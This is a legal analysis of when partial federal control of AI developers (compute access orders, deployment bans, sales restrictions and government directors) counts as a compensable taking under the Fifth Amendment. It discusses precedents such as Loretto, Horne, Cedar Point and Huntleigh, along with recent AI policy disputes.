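# When partial federal control of an AI developer requires compensation: regulatory takings analysis under US law

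## What the Takings Clause requires and which federal controls are at issue

The Takings Clause, the last part of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, reads "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." Under it, the federal government can acquire a farm for a highway even if the farmer doesn't want to sell, provided that it pays. This power is called eminent domain. "Just compensation" usually means fair market value, the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on.

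The Takings Clause puts the cost of taking property for a public use on the public instead of the owner, but it does not forbid the taking. The Constitution never expressly grants the power of eminent domain. *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) explains that the Supreme Court inferred this power in 1875 from the duty to pay. The Court has read "public use" broadly and mostly lets legislatures decide what qualifies. Many disputes are therefore about whether the government has taken something and, if so, what it was worth.

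The government might want to use or restrict the property of a company that develops frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), including its chips, its data centers and the models themselves. If the government seized the whole company, it would clearly owe compensation. The harder cases are those in which the company stays in private hands but loses some control over its property. A taking is a government act that the Takings Clause treats as acquiring private property. An act that only restricts how the owner uses the property, without seizing or occupying it, may be a regulatory taking.

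### How regulation came to count as a taking

In 1871 the Supreme Court held that the clause covered only the "direct appropriation" of property, and for about fifty years it rejected most claims that regulation alone had taken property. That changed with *Pennsylvania Coal Company v. Mahon* (1922).

The coal company had sold the surface of a plot in 1878 and kept the right to remove all the coal underneath. The buyer accepted the risk and waived any claim for damage from the mining. In 1921 Pennsylvania passed the Kohler Act, which prohibited mining anthracite in a way that made houses, streets or public buildings sink. The Mahons, who by then owned the surface, sued to stop the company from mining under their house.

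Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, conceded that government "hardly could go on" if it had to pay every time a general law lowered the value of someone's property. But he thought this concession needed a limit, or the constitutional protection of property would disappear. The company still owned its coal, but coal is valuable because someone can mine it at a profit, and a law that makes mining commercially impracticable has nearly the same effect as one that appropriates or destroys the coal. Holmes therefore stated the general rule that "if regulation goes too far it will be recognized as a taking."

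Holmes treated whether a regulation goes too far as a question of degree that depends on the facts. The loss in this case was large because the Act abolished a valuable interest that Pennsylvania law recognized as an estate in land. The public interest looked small to him because the case concerned a single private house, the Act ordinarily did not apply where one person owned both the surface and the coal, and a warning to the occupants would have kept them safe. He contrasted the Act with an earlier law that required mine owners to leave a pillar of coal along their boundaries. Under that law, each owner gave up some coal but gained protection from the neighbor's pillar.

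Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He argued that Pennsylvania had only stopped a dangerous use of the property, without appropriating the coal or using it itself, and that a legislature may do this without paying even when it rules out the only profitable use. If mining released poisonous gas, he reasoned, nobody would expect the state to buy the coal fields before stopping the mining. He also objected to how Holmes measured the loss, and would have compared the value of the coal that had to stay in the ground with the value of the whole property. Holmes won the case, but later courts have largely adopted Brandeis's approach to measurement and compare what an owner has lost with what the owner still has. A developer that has to withdraw a model will want to follow Holmes and argue that it has lost a valuable thing outright, while the government will want to follow Brandeis and reply that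 the model was dangerous and that the company has plenty of other business.

Holmes justified the limit by saying that the public may not get what it wants by "a shorter cut than the constitutional way of paying for the change." In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court put the point in terms of fairness. A shipbuilder had defaulted on a contract to build eleven boats for the Navy, and the government used its right under the contract to take over ten unfinished hulls and the materials on hand. Unpaid suppliers held liens on this property, which are claims enforceable against the property itself. Once the United States owned the property, the suppliers could not enforce their liens, because government property is immune from suit.

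The Court held that the government had taken the suppliers' liens and had to pay what the liens had been worth, whether or not anyone had meant to extinguish them. It reasoned that the clause bars the government from forcing "some people alone to bear public burdens" that in fairness the public as a whole should bear.

The *Armstrong* principle helps explain the law but is less useful for deciding cases, because every regulation burdens some people more than others. The *Armstrong* majority accepted that many losses from government action are not takings, and three justices dissented because they did not think that destroying the value of a lien was enough. The majority seems to have given the most weight to the fact that the suppliers lost the entire value of their liens and the government benefited directly. An order giving federal agencies free use of a developer's chips therefore resembles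 *Armstrong* fairly closely. An order that keeps a dangerous model off the market resembles it less, because the government gets nothing it can use.

### The order of questions

Over the following decades the Court turned these ideas into a set of tests. For a federal control on an AI developer, the questions come in this order:

1. Does the developer have private property that the clause protects? The Supreme Court has held that trade secrets qualify, while the status of patents is unclear, as Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*.
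2. Did the government compel the loss? A developer that freely agrees to a control, for example in a procurement contract, is in a much weaker position than one that obeys an order.
3. Did the government occupy or appropriate the property, or let other people enter it? If so, there is a physical taking and the government must pay even for a small or temporary intrusion, as the Court held in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021).
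4. Did the order destroy all of the property's value? Under the total-wipeout rule of *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, with narrow exceptions.
5. If the answers to the third and fourth questions are no, how do the *Penn Central* factors balance? This test, from a 1978 case about Grand Central Terminal, weighs the owner's economic loss, what investors could reasonably have expected the law to allow, and the character of the government's action.

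If the answer to the third or fourth question is yes, there is a per se taking, and the court does not weigh the public benefit against the private loss. Under *Penn Central* balancing, the court weighs both, and the outcome is much harder to predict. In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court described flexibility as a central feature of regulatory takings law.

The fourth and fifth questions also depend on the unit of property, the whole against which a court measures the loss. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, $3 billion of it from one model, and the government bans that model. The loss is 100 percent of revenue if the court treats the model as the unit, but 30 percent if it treats the whole company as the unit.

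Most of the precedents concern land. Musser applies the tests in much the same order to laws that force AI companies to disclose trade secrets, and finds little case law on how the later tests apply there. Any answer about models or board seats therefore has to rely on analogies, some of them loose.

### Four kinds of control

The first control is compelled access to compute, meaning the chips, data centers and rented cloud capacity that developers use to train and run models. For example, the government might order a developer to reserve a fifth of its largest cluster for the Department of Energy for twelve months, free of charge.

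A deployment ban is a federal order that forbids a developer from releasing a model or keeping it available. For instance, the Commerce Department might tell a developer to withdraw its newest model from all customers until further notice.

Restrictions on commercial use leave the model on the market but limit who may buy it or what buyers may do with it. For example, an order might allow sales only to American companies that have passed a federal security check.

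Finally, a government director is a member of the company's board whom the government appoints or must approve. An order might reserve two of nine board seats for people the Secretary of Commerce chooses and bar the company from starting a large training run without their consent.

Under all four controls, the shareholders keep their shares and the company keeps its assets, so the government does not become the owner. If the government bought the company, the shareholders would agree to a price, and no question of a taking would arise. If it seized the company by eminent domain, it would normally go to court itself and file for title. The Congressional Research Service notes that by filing, the government essentially admits that it owes some compensation, so the dispute is about public use and the amount. Under the four controls the government makes no such admission, and the developer has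 to sue and show that a taking happened, in a suit called inverse condemnation. Against the United States, such a suit normally goes to the Court of Federal Claims (the Claims Court), which hears large compensation claims against the federal government, and then on appeal to the Federal Circuit.

Several of these controls are no longer hypothetical. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) covers a temporary government-directed restriction on access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 and President Trump's interest in public equity stakes in leading developers. Commentators expect federal control to keep growing gradually while the companies remain privately owned, a process they call "soft nationalization".

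The argument for this forecast starts from the idea that the government can control many of the things it cares about, such as who can use a model with strong hacking abilities, without owning or running the company. The Cairo Review describes three stages of control. In the first, the government seeks information through reporting and model evaluations. In the second, it requires permission for some training runs and releases, and limits who may use the riskier capabilities. In the third, it directs computing capacity and demands priority access to hardware. Full nationalization becomes a serious option only if all these measures fail or a crisis intervenes. Deployment bans and restrictions on commercial use fit the second stage, and compelled access to compute fits the third. Government directors do not clearly fit any stage, although they could come with a public equity stake.

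This is a forecast, and the evidence for it is mixed. The executive order on frontier models that followed in June 2026 rejected licensing and set up a voluntary route for giving the government early access. The forecast rests partly on cost, because a takeover would raise compensation questions that the government could not resolve quickly. Seizure would certainly require compensation. Partial control might too, and that risk differs a good deal among the four controls.

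### What follows from a finding either way

If a developer sues over a deployment ban and the Claims Court finds a taking, the ban stays in force. The court can award money but generally does not issue injunctions, so the government may keep the ban and pay compensation. A finding of a taking therefore does not mean that the ban is unlawful or even unwise.

If the court instead finds no taking, the government owes no compensation under the clause, but the ban could still be unlawful for other reasons. Congress may never have given the agency the power to issue it, or the ban may violate the First Amendment's protection of speech, or it may be so arbitrary that it denies the developer due process.

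The Supreme Court used to blur the question of whether a regulation is valid with the question of whether it is a taking. In *Agins v. City of Tiburon* (1980), it suggested that a zoning law is a taking if it does not substantially advance a legitimate state interest, and a federal appeals court later relied on that phrase to strike down rent-control laws. The justices unanimously abandoned this test in *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005). They held that a test of whether a regulation works belongs to due process and "has no proper place in our takings jurisprudence" (quoted in Mondaq's *Supreme Court Hands Down First of Three Expected Property Rights Rulings*, 2005). SCOTUSblog's *Summary and Analysis of Lingle* explains that validity is a separate question that comes before the question of a taking. A developer that sues for compensation therefore argues on the assumption that the order was valid.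 Compensation does not make an invalid order valid, and the developer's remedy for such an order is to have another court set it aside.

Courts can treat state laws differently. Musser recounts how a federal appeals court struck down an entire Massachusetts statute that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas, because it gave them no way to claim compensation. Companies can usually seek compensation for federal controls, because the Tucker Act gives the United States' consent to suits for money that rest on the Constitution.

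A developer may well prefer to have an order set aside even where it could win compensation, because the government generally pays for the property it takes but not for the indirect losses that follow. The Supreme Court has made exceptions. When the government took over a laundry during the Second World War, for example, it had to pay for the customers the business lost as well as for the use of the plant.

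## Is there private property, and did the government force the loss?

A developer that sues for compensation first has to name the property it lost. Under the Federal Circuit's two-step test in *Huntleigh USA v US* (2008), the claimant must have held a valid property interest when the government acted, and the government's act must amount to a taking of that interest. Most developers will pass the first step for at least some of their assets. Connecting the asset to the loss is harder, because companies usually sue over lost revenue, and they do not own their future revenue.

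### What a developer owns

The Takings Clause clearly covers data centers and chips, since land and buildings are real property and chips are personal property. But many developers rent a large part of their capacity, and then the form of the contract matters. In *Duckett & Company v. United States* (1924), the Supreme Court held that a company could claim compensation for its lease on a pier that the government took over during the First World War, because the government had taken the pier itself and with it the tenant's interest. A developer could rely on that ruling if it leases a particular hall of servers. If it instead buys computing time on whichever machines a cloud provider has free, it holds only the provider's promise, and government action that makes that promise worthless is not necessarily a taking.

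Trade secrets have counted as property since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data. They matter more to AI developers than to most companies because, as Musser explains, other kinds of intellectual property cover little of what a developer makes. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior). Patents cover specific inventions but not abstract ideas, such as a new algorithm. Two rulings have also raised doubt about whether patents are property at all. The Federal Circuit held in 2006 that a patent owner has no constitutional claim when the government infringes the patent, and in 2018 the Supreme Court called patents "public franchises" that the executive branch can sometimes cancel.

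A court would therefore very probably treat secret weights as property, but the property right is limited. Trade secret law protects the owner against people who obtain or use the secret wrongfully, but it does not guarantee that the owner may sell a product made with it. An order to publish the weights would destroy the secret, whereas an order to withdraw the model from customers would leave it intact, so the developer would have to argue that it had lost a valuable use of the weights. Weights that a developer has already let anyone download are no longer secret.

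Customer contracts are also property, although they are often less valuable than they look. Huntleigh's customers could generally end their contracts with 30 to 90 days' notice, and the trial court counted this against the company. Similarly, a subscriber who pays an AI developer $20 a month and can cancel at any time has promised the developer very little future revenue.

The remaining question is whether the business as a whole is property. Courts recognize goodwill, which includes a company's reputation, and going-concern value, which comes from the tendency of existing customers to keep coming back. In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), a bank that sold certificates of deposit to people saving for college accused a Florida state agency of false advertising for a competing product. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices of the Supreme Court, agreed that the assets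 of a business, including its goodwill, are property. But he held that the activity of making a profit is not, because the hallmark of property is the right to exclude others. The case arose under the Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause, so it is not a direct precedent on takings, but the same distinction is easy to apply to them. A developer therefore has a stronger claim if it sues over its weights, chips and contracts than if it sues over the business of selling AI.

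### Why lost business is usually not enough

From 1974, federal law made airlines responsible for screening passengers and baggage, and most hired contractors such as Huntleigh. By November 2001, Huntleigh had contracts with about 75 airlines at some 35 airports, and no major airline had dropped it in ten years. After the September 11 attacks, Congress gave all screening to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration. The statute left Huntleigh with nobody to sell its services to, although it did not expressly forbid private screening.

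Congress had promised "adequate compensation" if the agency took over existing screening contracts, but the agency did the work itself, so Huntleigh had no claim under the statute. On Huntleigh's takings claim, the government accepted that the company's contracts, goodwill and going-concern value were property. Huntleigh argued that Congress had nationalized its operations, but the Federal Circuit concluded that Congress had changed the airlines' duties and that Huntleigh's losses were an indirect result. The court held that the government had frustrated the company's business expectations but had not taken its property, and Huntleigh recovered nothing.

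The court relied mainly on *Omnia Commercial Company v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy a large quantity of steel plate below the market price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire production for 1918 and told it not to deliver to Omnia. The Supreme Court accepted that the contract was property, but it held that the government had taken the steel, not the contract, which "was not appropriated, but ended."

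The Federal Circuit had already applied the same reasoning to two companies. One ran a heliport in Washington, D.C., and lost its customers when the Federal Aviation Administration banned most flights near the city. The other built vehicles to carry spent nuclear fuel, but the President then blocked the operation of the plant that would have supplied the fuel.

Huntleigh's loss looks more like a taking than either of these, because the government then did the company's work itself. A developer in a similar position probably could not persuade a court to limit the ruling to markets that Congress created. Airlines bought screening because federal law required it, and no federal law requires anyone to buy access to an AI model, but no federal mandate had created the demand for Omnia's steel either.

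It matters more whom the government regulates. Suppose a developer earns $3 billion a year from one model, $500 million of it from banks. If the Treasury forbids banks to use the model, it has regulated the banks, and the developer, like Huntleigh, has no takings claim for the lost sales. If the Commerce Department instead orders the developer to stop selling to banks, the loss is the same $500 million, but the order restricts what the developer may do with its own property, so the claim proceeds to the later questions. The same distinction applies to rented compute. If the government requisitions a cloud provider's chips, the provider has a claim for the chips, but a customer that only bought computing time has no claim, like Omnia.

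### Permission that the government can withdraw

Some business assets depend on the government's permission. Mitchell Arms, a gun importer, had federal permits to bring in semiautomatic rifles. In 1989 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms suspended and later revoked the permits because it had decided the rifles were not suitable for sporting purposes. The Federal Circuit held in *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993) that this was not a taking. The company still owned its rifles. It had lost the chance to sell them in the United States, and that chance had always depended on the permits.

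*American Pelagic Fishing Company v. United States* (2004) was a harder case. The company fitted out a 369-foot trawler to catch Atlantic mackerel and herring, and obtained the permits it needed. Congress then canceled the permits and kept ships of that size out of the fishery. The company argued that it had lost the use of its ship, which it certainly owned, and the Claims Court awarded it about $37 million. The Federal Circuit reversed, holding that owning the ship had never included a right to fish in those waters, because Congress had asserted federal control over fishing there in 1976, long before the company bought the ship.

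This reasoning does not easily apply to a model that needs no license. No federal statute requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model to American customers. The developer can therefore argue that the right to use and sell the model comes with owning it, as it does for most goods. The government can reply that *American Pelagic* did not depend on the permits alone, and that nobody has ever had an unlimited right to sell dangerous products. But in *American Pelagic*, Congress had claimed control over the fish, and it has made no comparable claim over AI models. The government's reply is more relevant to what investors could reasonably expect than to whether there was any property.

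Sales abroad are different because the government has long required licenses to export sensitive technology, so a developer that loses foreign customers to an export rule looks much more like Mitchell Arms. A new licensing law for frontier models would also change the analysis for domestic sales. A license would probably not be property if the government could revoke it, and anyone who trained a model after the law passed would know that its sale depended on permission. Developers with models already on the market would have a stronger claim, because they built those models when the law required no permission.

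### xAI's claim against California

The first prominent takings claim by an AI developer concerns trade secrets. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025, over AB 2013, which has been in force since January 1, 2026. The law requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points and whether the data includes copyrighted material.

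xAI argues in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that developers compete by finding good data that their rivals are not using, and that the required summary would give those rivals a roadmap. It alleges both a per se taking and a regulatory taking. It also argues that the law is too vague and compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. Because the Claims Court hears only claims against the United States, xAI asked a federal district court to stop California from enforcing the law against the company.

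Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found that xAI had written about AI companies in general and said little about its own practices. For example, it had not alleged that its datasets were unique or its data-cleaning methods distinctive. The judge criticized this "generalized, abstract pleading" but accepted that details about datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026).

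xAI also had a practical problem. It had posted a short disclosure the day after it sued, and it described that disclosure as revealing no trade secrets. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted general summaries as well. If California accepts summaries like these, it is hard to see what secret the law forces anyone to reveal. Sokhansanj also identifies a point in xAI's favor, which is that the law reaches back to models released since January 2022, before developers could have known about the duty to disclose.

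xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court had published no decision by November 28. The takings claim is part of the appeal, although the appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief. Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case in the meantime, and developers still have to comply with the law.

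The ruling does not weaken the case for treating weights as property. xAI lost at this stage because it had not identified a particular secret. A developer whose weights the government wanted to publish could identify the exact files, show what it spent to produce them, and describe how it kept them secure.

### When "voluntary" cooperation is compelled

If a developer gives up property freely, the government has not taken it. The main federal program for reviewing frontier models is officially voluntary, so developers that take part may have no takings claim.

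President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models." The agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose those partners together. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or approval for new models.

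The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the order largely at face value, as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing, and warns that major developers may decline to take part. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, also emphasizes that a company faces no legally enforceable penalty for staying out.

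Critics cite later events to argue that the program is not really voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced them out of public use. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying publicly that the government had requested the limit. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic serves as a threat to every other developer, making the program voluntary "in name only." *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with a different political outlook, reaches much the same conclusion and adds that nobody knows what a company must do to get approval. Conner's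 *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) reports that the administration had still not released the framework by mid-October.

Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, traces the pressure on developers to federal purchasing. The large developers all sell to the government and want to sell more. An agency can make participation a condition of a contract, or give participants a better score when it compares bids. A prime contractor can then require participation from its suppliers, including developers that have no federal contract. Developers had also seen the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, a designation that a federal appeals court upheld in September 2026.

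Liu and the Congressional Research Service mostly describe the order's text, while the critics describe the administration's conduct, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. For a takings claim, the conduct matters more. But courts distinguish economic pressure from legal compulsion, and much of the pressure Tillipman describes is economic.

Recent Medicare cases show how much economic pressure courts will tolerate. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the government negotiates what Medicare pays for certain drugs. A manufacturer that refuses must pay a very heavy tax unless it withdraws all its products from Medicare and Medicaid, which together account for close to half of American spending on prescription drugs. Several manufacturers argued that the government was taking their drugs at a price it had dictated. In 2025 the Second Circuit, in *Boehringer Ingelheim*, and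 the Third Circuit, in *Bristol Myers Squibb*, rejected the argument because no company has to sell to these programs. One of the three judges on the Third Circuit panel dissented and would have found that the statute compelled the companies to take part.

If manufacturers are free to leave a market of that size, a developer will struggle to prove that federal contracts compel it to do anything. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, $600 million of it from federal agencies, and the agencies will buy only from developers that submit their models for review. Under the reasoning in the Medicare cases, the developer makes a business decision when it chooses between submitting its models and losing 6 percent of its revenue.

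A drug company that leaves Medicare can still sell to private insurers and hospitals, but a developer that refuses a request and then receives an export control order like Anthropic's may lose its private customers too. If officials tell a developer to delay a release or face such an order, the developer has a good argument that it did not choose freely. It would need evidence of the threat, however, and a court may not infer one from the treatment of another company. OpenAI's public statement refers to a request. Anthropic has a much simpler argument that it was compelled, because it received an order.

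The government can also affect one company by pressuring another, as it allegedly did in *A&D Auto Sales v. United States* (2014). In 2009 the Treasury rescued General Motors and Chrysler, and both companies ended many of their dealers' franchises in bankruptcy. The dealers alleged that the Treasury had made this a condition of the money. The government asked the Federal Circuit to dismiss the case, citing *Omnia* among other arguments.

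The court refused to dismiss the case. It held that the franchises were property and that *Omnia* did not settle the matter, because the dealers alleged that ending their contracts was the government's aim and not just a side effect. Whether the Treasury had coerced the carmakers or only made them an offer depended on facts that the court did not yet have. But the dealers also needed to allege that their franchises would have been worth something without the rescue, and their complaint had not done so. That value was doubtful if both carmakers would otherwise have collapsed. The court let the dealers amend the complaint, but they lost in the Claims Court in 2019 after a trial.

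*A&D* therefore narrows the rule in *Huntleigh* without making such claims easy to win. For example, officials might approve a federal loan to a cloud provider only if it stops renting chips to a certain developer. The developer could argue, as the dealers did, that the government targeted its contract. Proving that the contract had value would be easier than it was for the dealers if the provider was financially healthy and the contract would otherwise have continued. But the developer would still have to prove that the officials coerced the provider, and a healthy company can turn down a loan more easily than a bankrupt one can.

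### Orders that exceed an agency's authority

Even a compelled loss may not count as a taking if the official who caused it had no authority to act for the United States. The Center for American Progress argues that Congress has never explicitly authorized the President to control the release of AI models. That argument could hurt a developer suing for compensation, because the government can defend itself by arguing that its own order was unauthorized.

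The Federal Circuit limited this defense in *Darby Development Company v. United States* (2024). During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords from evicting many tenants who had not paid rent. In 2021 the Supreme Court concluded that the agency had almost certainly exceeded its powers. Landlords sued for compensation, but the Claims Court dismissed the case, reasoning that an unauthorized order cannot be a taking.

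A divided Federal Circuit reversed, distinguishing unlawful acts from unauthorized ones. Officials who act within the general scope of their duties, for example by trying in good faith to carry out a statute, can commit a taking even if they misread the statute. The government escapes liability only if they step outside their normal role or do something Congress has clearly forbidden. The CDC had relied on a public health statute that it administered, so its order counted as authorized for this purpose. The court also held that the landlords had stated a claim for a physical taking.

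Under *Darby*, a Commerce Department order that stretched the export control laws to cover American users would probably count as authorized, since the department administers those laws. The disclaimer in Executive Order 14409 would not change this. It provides that one part of that executive order does not create a power to license models, but it does not bar the department from using powers it has under other laws.

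The developer might also want a district court to strike the order down. It generally cannot pursue that suit and a compensation claim at the same time, because a federal statute bars the Claims Court from hearing a claim while the plaintiff has another suit pending against the United States over substantially the same facts. But it has six years to bring the compensation claim, so it can usually challenge the order first and then sue for what it lost while the order was in force.

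An informal request is the hardest government action to challenge as a taking. If a White House adviser calls a developer and asks it to hold back a model, the adviser may not be acting under any statute, and the developer may be free to refuse. The government could then argue that the request was unauthorized and that the developer complied voluntarily, even if the call delayed the release as long as a formal order would have.

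## Compelled access to compute and the rule on physical takings

If a developer owns its chips and receives a binding order to share them with the government, a court would next ask whether the order is a physical taking, which requires compensation however good the government's reasons. Of the four controls, compelled access to compute is the most likely to meet this test. But the test comes from cases about buildings, crops and farmland, and it is unclear how it applies when a federal agency uses a company's machines remotely.

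### How the rule developed

In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held that any permanent physical occupation of property is a taking, even if the owner loses almost nothing and the public gains a lot. The case concerned a New York law that required landlords to accept cable television equipment on their buildings, normally for a single payment of $1. The equipment on Jean Loretto's apartment building consisted of a cable about half an inch thick and a few metal boxes. The Court said the size of the occupation affects only the amount of compensation, which it left to the state courts.

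Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion explained that a regulation usually limits one of an owner's rights, such as the right to build higher, while an occupation removes several at once, because the owner can no longer use the space, keep the occupier out of it or sell it for much. The cable company argued that Loretto could have avoided the law by not renting out apartments. Marshall answered that this would allow the government to requisition some of a landlord's apartments as permanent government offices. An order to hand over server racks would be much like that requisition.

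*Loretto* was about a building, but much of a data center's value is in its chips, which are movable. The Court extended the rule to movable property in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal program required raisin growers to give part of their crop to a government committee free of charge, 47 percent in one season and 30 percent in the next. The committee sold the raisins or gave them away, and returned any profit to the growers. That return was less than the cost of producing the crop in one of those seasons and zero in the other. The government fined the Horne family about $680,000 after they turned away its trucks.

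The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the family and rejected two arguments that the government would probably repeat against an AI developer. First, the government argued that the growers kept an interest in the profits. The Court held that such payments count toward compensation but do not prevent a taking, so the government could not avoid the rule by promising a developer a share of the government's earnings from the chips. Second, the government argued that the growers could have sold their grapes for wine instead. The Court replied that selling raisins is not a special privilege that the government may grant in exchange for 47 percent of the crop. By the same reasoning, arguing that nobody has to train frontier models would not help the government.

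The Court accepted that a limit on production could cost growers just as much without being a physical taking. Courts would therefore apply *Penn Central* balancing to an order that forbids a developer to use a tenth of its chips, but would treat an order to hand those chips to the Department of Energy as a per se taking, even though the developer's loss is the same. The Court reasoned that the means the government uses matter under the Constitution, as well as the result.

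The U.S. Supreme Court then applied the rule to intermittent entry in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). A California regulation let union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, to talk to workers. Cedar Point, a strawberry grower, complained that organizers had arrived at five one morning and disturbed its workers with bullhorns. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the regulation was a physical taking.

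Chief Justice John Roberts began with the right to exclude, which he called a fundamental element of property. Without the regulation, California law would have let the growers keep the organizers out. The regulation gave other people a right to enter the land rather than restricting how the growers used it, and the state had to pay for that right even though the organizers used it only some of the time. Roberts saw no reason to treat access for 365 days a year differently from access for 364. He also relied on a 1946 case in which military planes flew low over a chicken farm. The Court found a taking there, although the planes flew over the farm on only 4 percent of takeoffs and 7 percent of landings at the nearby airport.

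Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the state had regulated the growers' right to exclude without appropriating anything, and that a court should have judged the regulation by *Penn Central* balancing. The organizers gained no lease or other traditional interest in the land, he wrote, and the growers lost the power to exclude a few people for about 4 percent of the year. He read the earlier cases as reserving automatic compensation for permanent occupation or permanent access. He also listed many laws that let officials enter private property, for example to inspect meat plants, preschools and foster homes, and feared that the new rule would make them unworkable.

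### The exceptions and the tests for permit conditions

Roberts answered this concern with several exceptions. One is that an isolated trespass is not a taking. If a federal investigator enters the wrong server room once, the company may be able to sue for trespass, but the entry is not a taking because the government has not claimed a right to come back. Breyer doubted that courts could apply this exception consistently. He asked how many times a year a school bus could stop on private land for the children to picnic before the trespass became a taking.

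The government also does not take property when it enforces a long-standing limit on ownership. A landowner never had the right to maintain a nuisance, keep out people trying to avert a disaster, or stop the police from carrying out a lawful search. *Per Se Non-Takings*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, collects a wide range of such limits, along with categorical exclusions for emergencies, law enforcement and national security. It argues that a court that prefers firm rules will not necessarily favor owners, because many firm rules deny compensation.

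If a model were carrying out a cyberattack and federal engineers entered the data center to disconnect it, the government could probably rely on the necessity exception. It would have a much weaker case if it wanted a year of free computing for its own research. The exception concerns imminent harm, and a shortage of chips at a federal laboratory is an ordinary need that the government can meet by buying computing time.

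Finally, the government may require access as a condition of a permit or other benefit, within limits that come from two land-use cases. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to build a larger house on their beachfront lot. The commission would grant the permit only if they let the public walk along their part of the beach. The Court held that such a condition must have an "essential nexus" to the harm that would justify refusing the permit. The commission's condition failed this test because its concern was that the house would block the view of the ocean from the road, and letting people already on the beach walk past the house would not restore that view.

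*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added that the condition must be roughly proportional to the harm. A store owner wanted a bigger shop and a paved parking lot, and the city demanded part of her land for a public greenway and a bicycle path. Flooding and traffic were real concerns, so there was a nexus. But the city could have kept the floodplain clear without opening it to the public, and it had not shown that the path would offset the extra traffic.

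Suppose that a federal agency will approve a new data center only if the developer gives the government a tenth of its compute. The harms from the data center might include its demand for electricity and water, but free computing for the government would not reduce either, so the condition would fail the *Nollan* test. A condition that the developer pay for new power lines would pass that test, but the agency would then have to show under *Dolan* that the amount roughly matched the strain on the grid.

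### One order in four forms

Consider a developer that owns 100,000 AI chips and must give the government 10 percent of their capacity for a year. If chips rent for $2 an hour, the use of 10,000 of them for a year is worth about $175 million. The order could take any of these forms:

| Form | What the government gets | Is it a physical taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal hardware | Space, power and cooling for its own machines in the developer's data center | Yes |
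| Reserved racks | Exclusive use of 10,000 of the developer's chips | Very probably |
| Remote jobs | A tenth of the computing time on machines that the developer keeps running | Contested |
| Duty to serve | The right to buy a tenth of the capacity as a customer | Probably not |

Installing federal hardware in the developer's building would be a physical taking under *Loretto*, even if it were only one rack. The compensation could still be modest. If the hall was partly empty, the developer loses only the value of the space and the utilities, but if it has to remove 10,000 working chips to make room, its loss approaches $175 million.

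If the government reserved racks, it would argue that the chips never leave the building and still belong to the developer. In *Horne*, some of the raisins also stayed on private premises, where packers had set them aside, but the committee acquired title to them. But the government can commit a physical taking without acquiring title. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Court held that the government took a coal mine when it seized control of it during the Second World War to prevent a strike. Returning the racks after a year would reduce the compensation but not defeat the claim.

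A duty to serve the government as a paying customer is closer to ordinary regulation. In *FCC v. Florida Power* (1987), electric utilities had agreed to rent space on their poles to cable companies, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then cut the rent. The Supreme Court found no physical taking. In *Yee v. City of Escondido* (1992), it reached the same result for owners of mobile home parks who had to accept low rents. In both cases the owners had chosen to rent, and the Court left open whether forcing an owner to accept a tenant would be a physical taking.

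A developer that already rents computing time to federal agencies therefore could not use the rule on physical takings to challenge a cap on its prices. It would have a better argument if it had never dealt with the government and an order forced it to start. *Liggett & Myers v. United States* (1927) gives that argument some support, because the Court treated a compulsory order of tobacco for the Navy as a taking, but in that case the government took physical goods. In practice, the price the government pays matters more. If it pays the market rate of $2 an hour, the developer has already received roughly what a court would award. If it pays 50 cents, about $131 million a year is in dispute.

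### Federal jobs on the developer's machines

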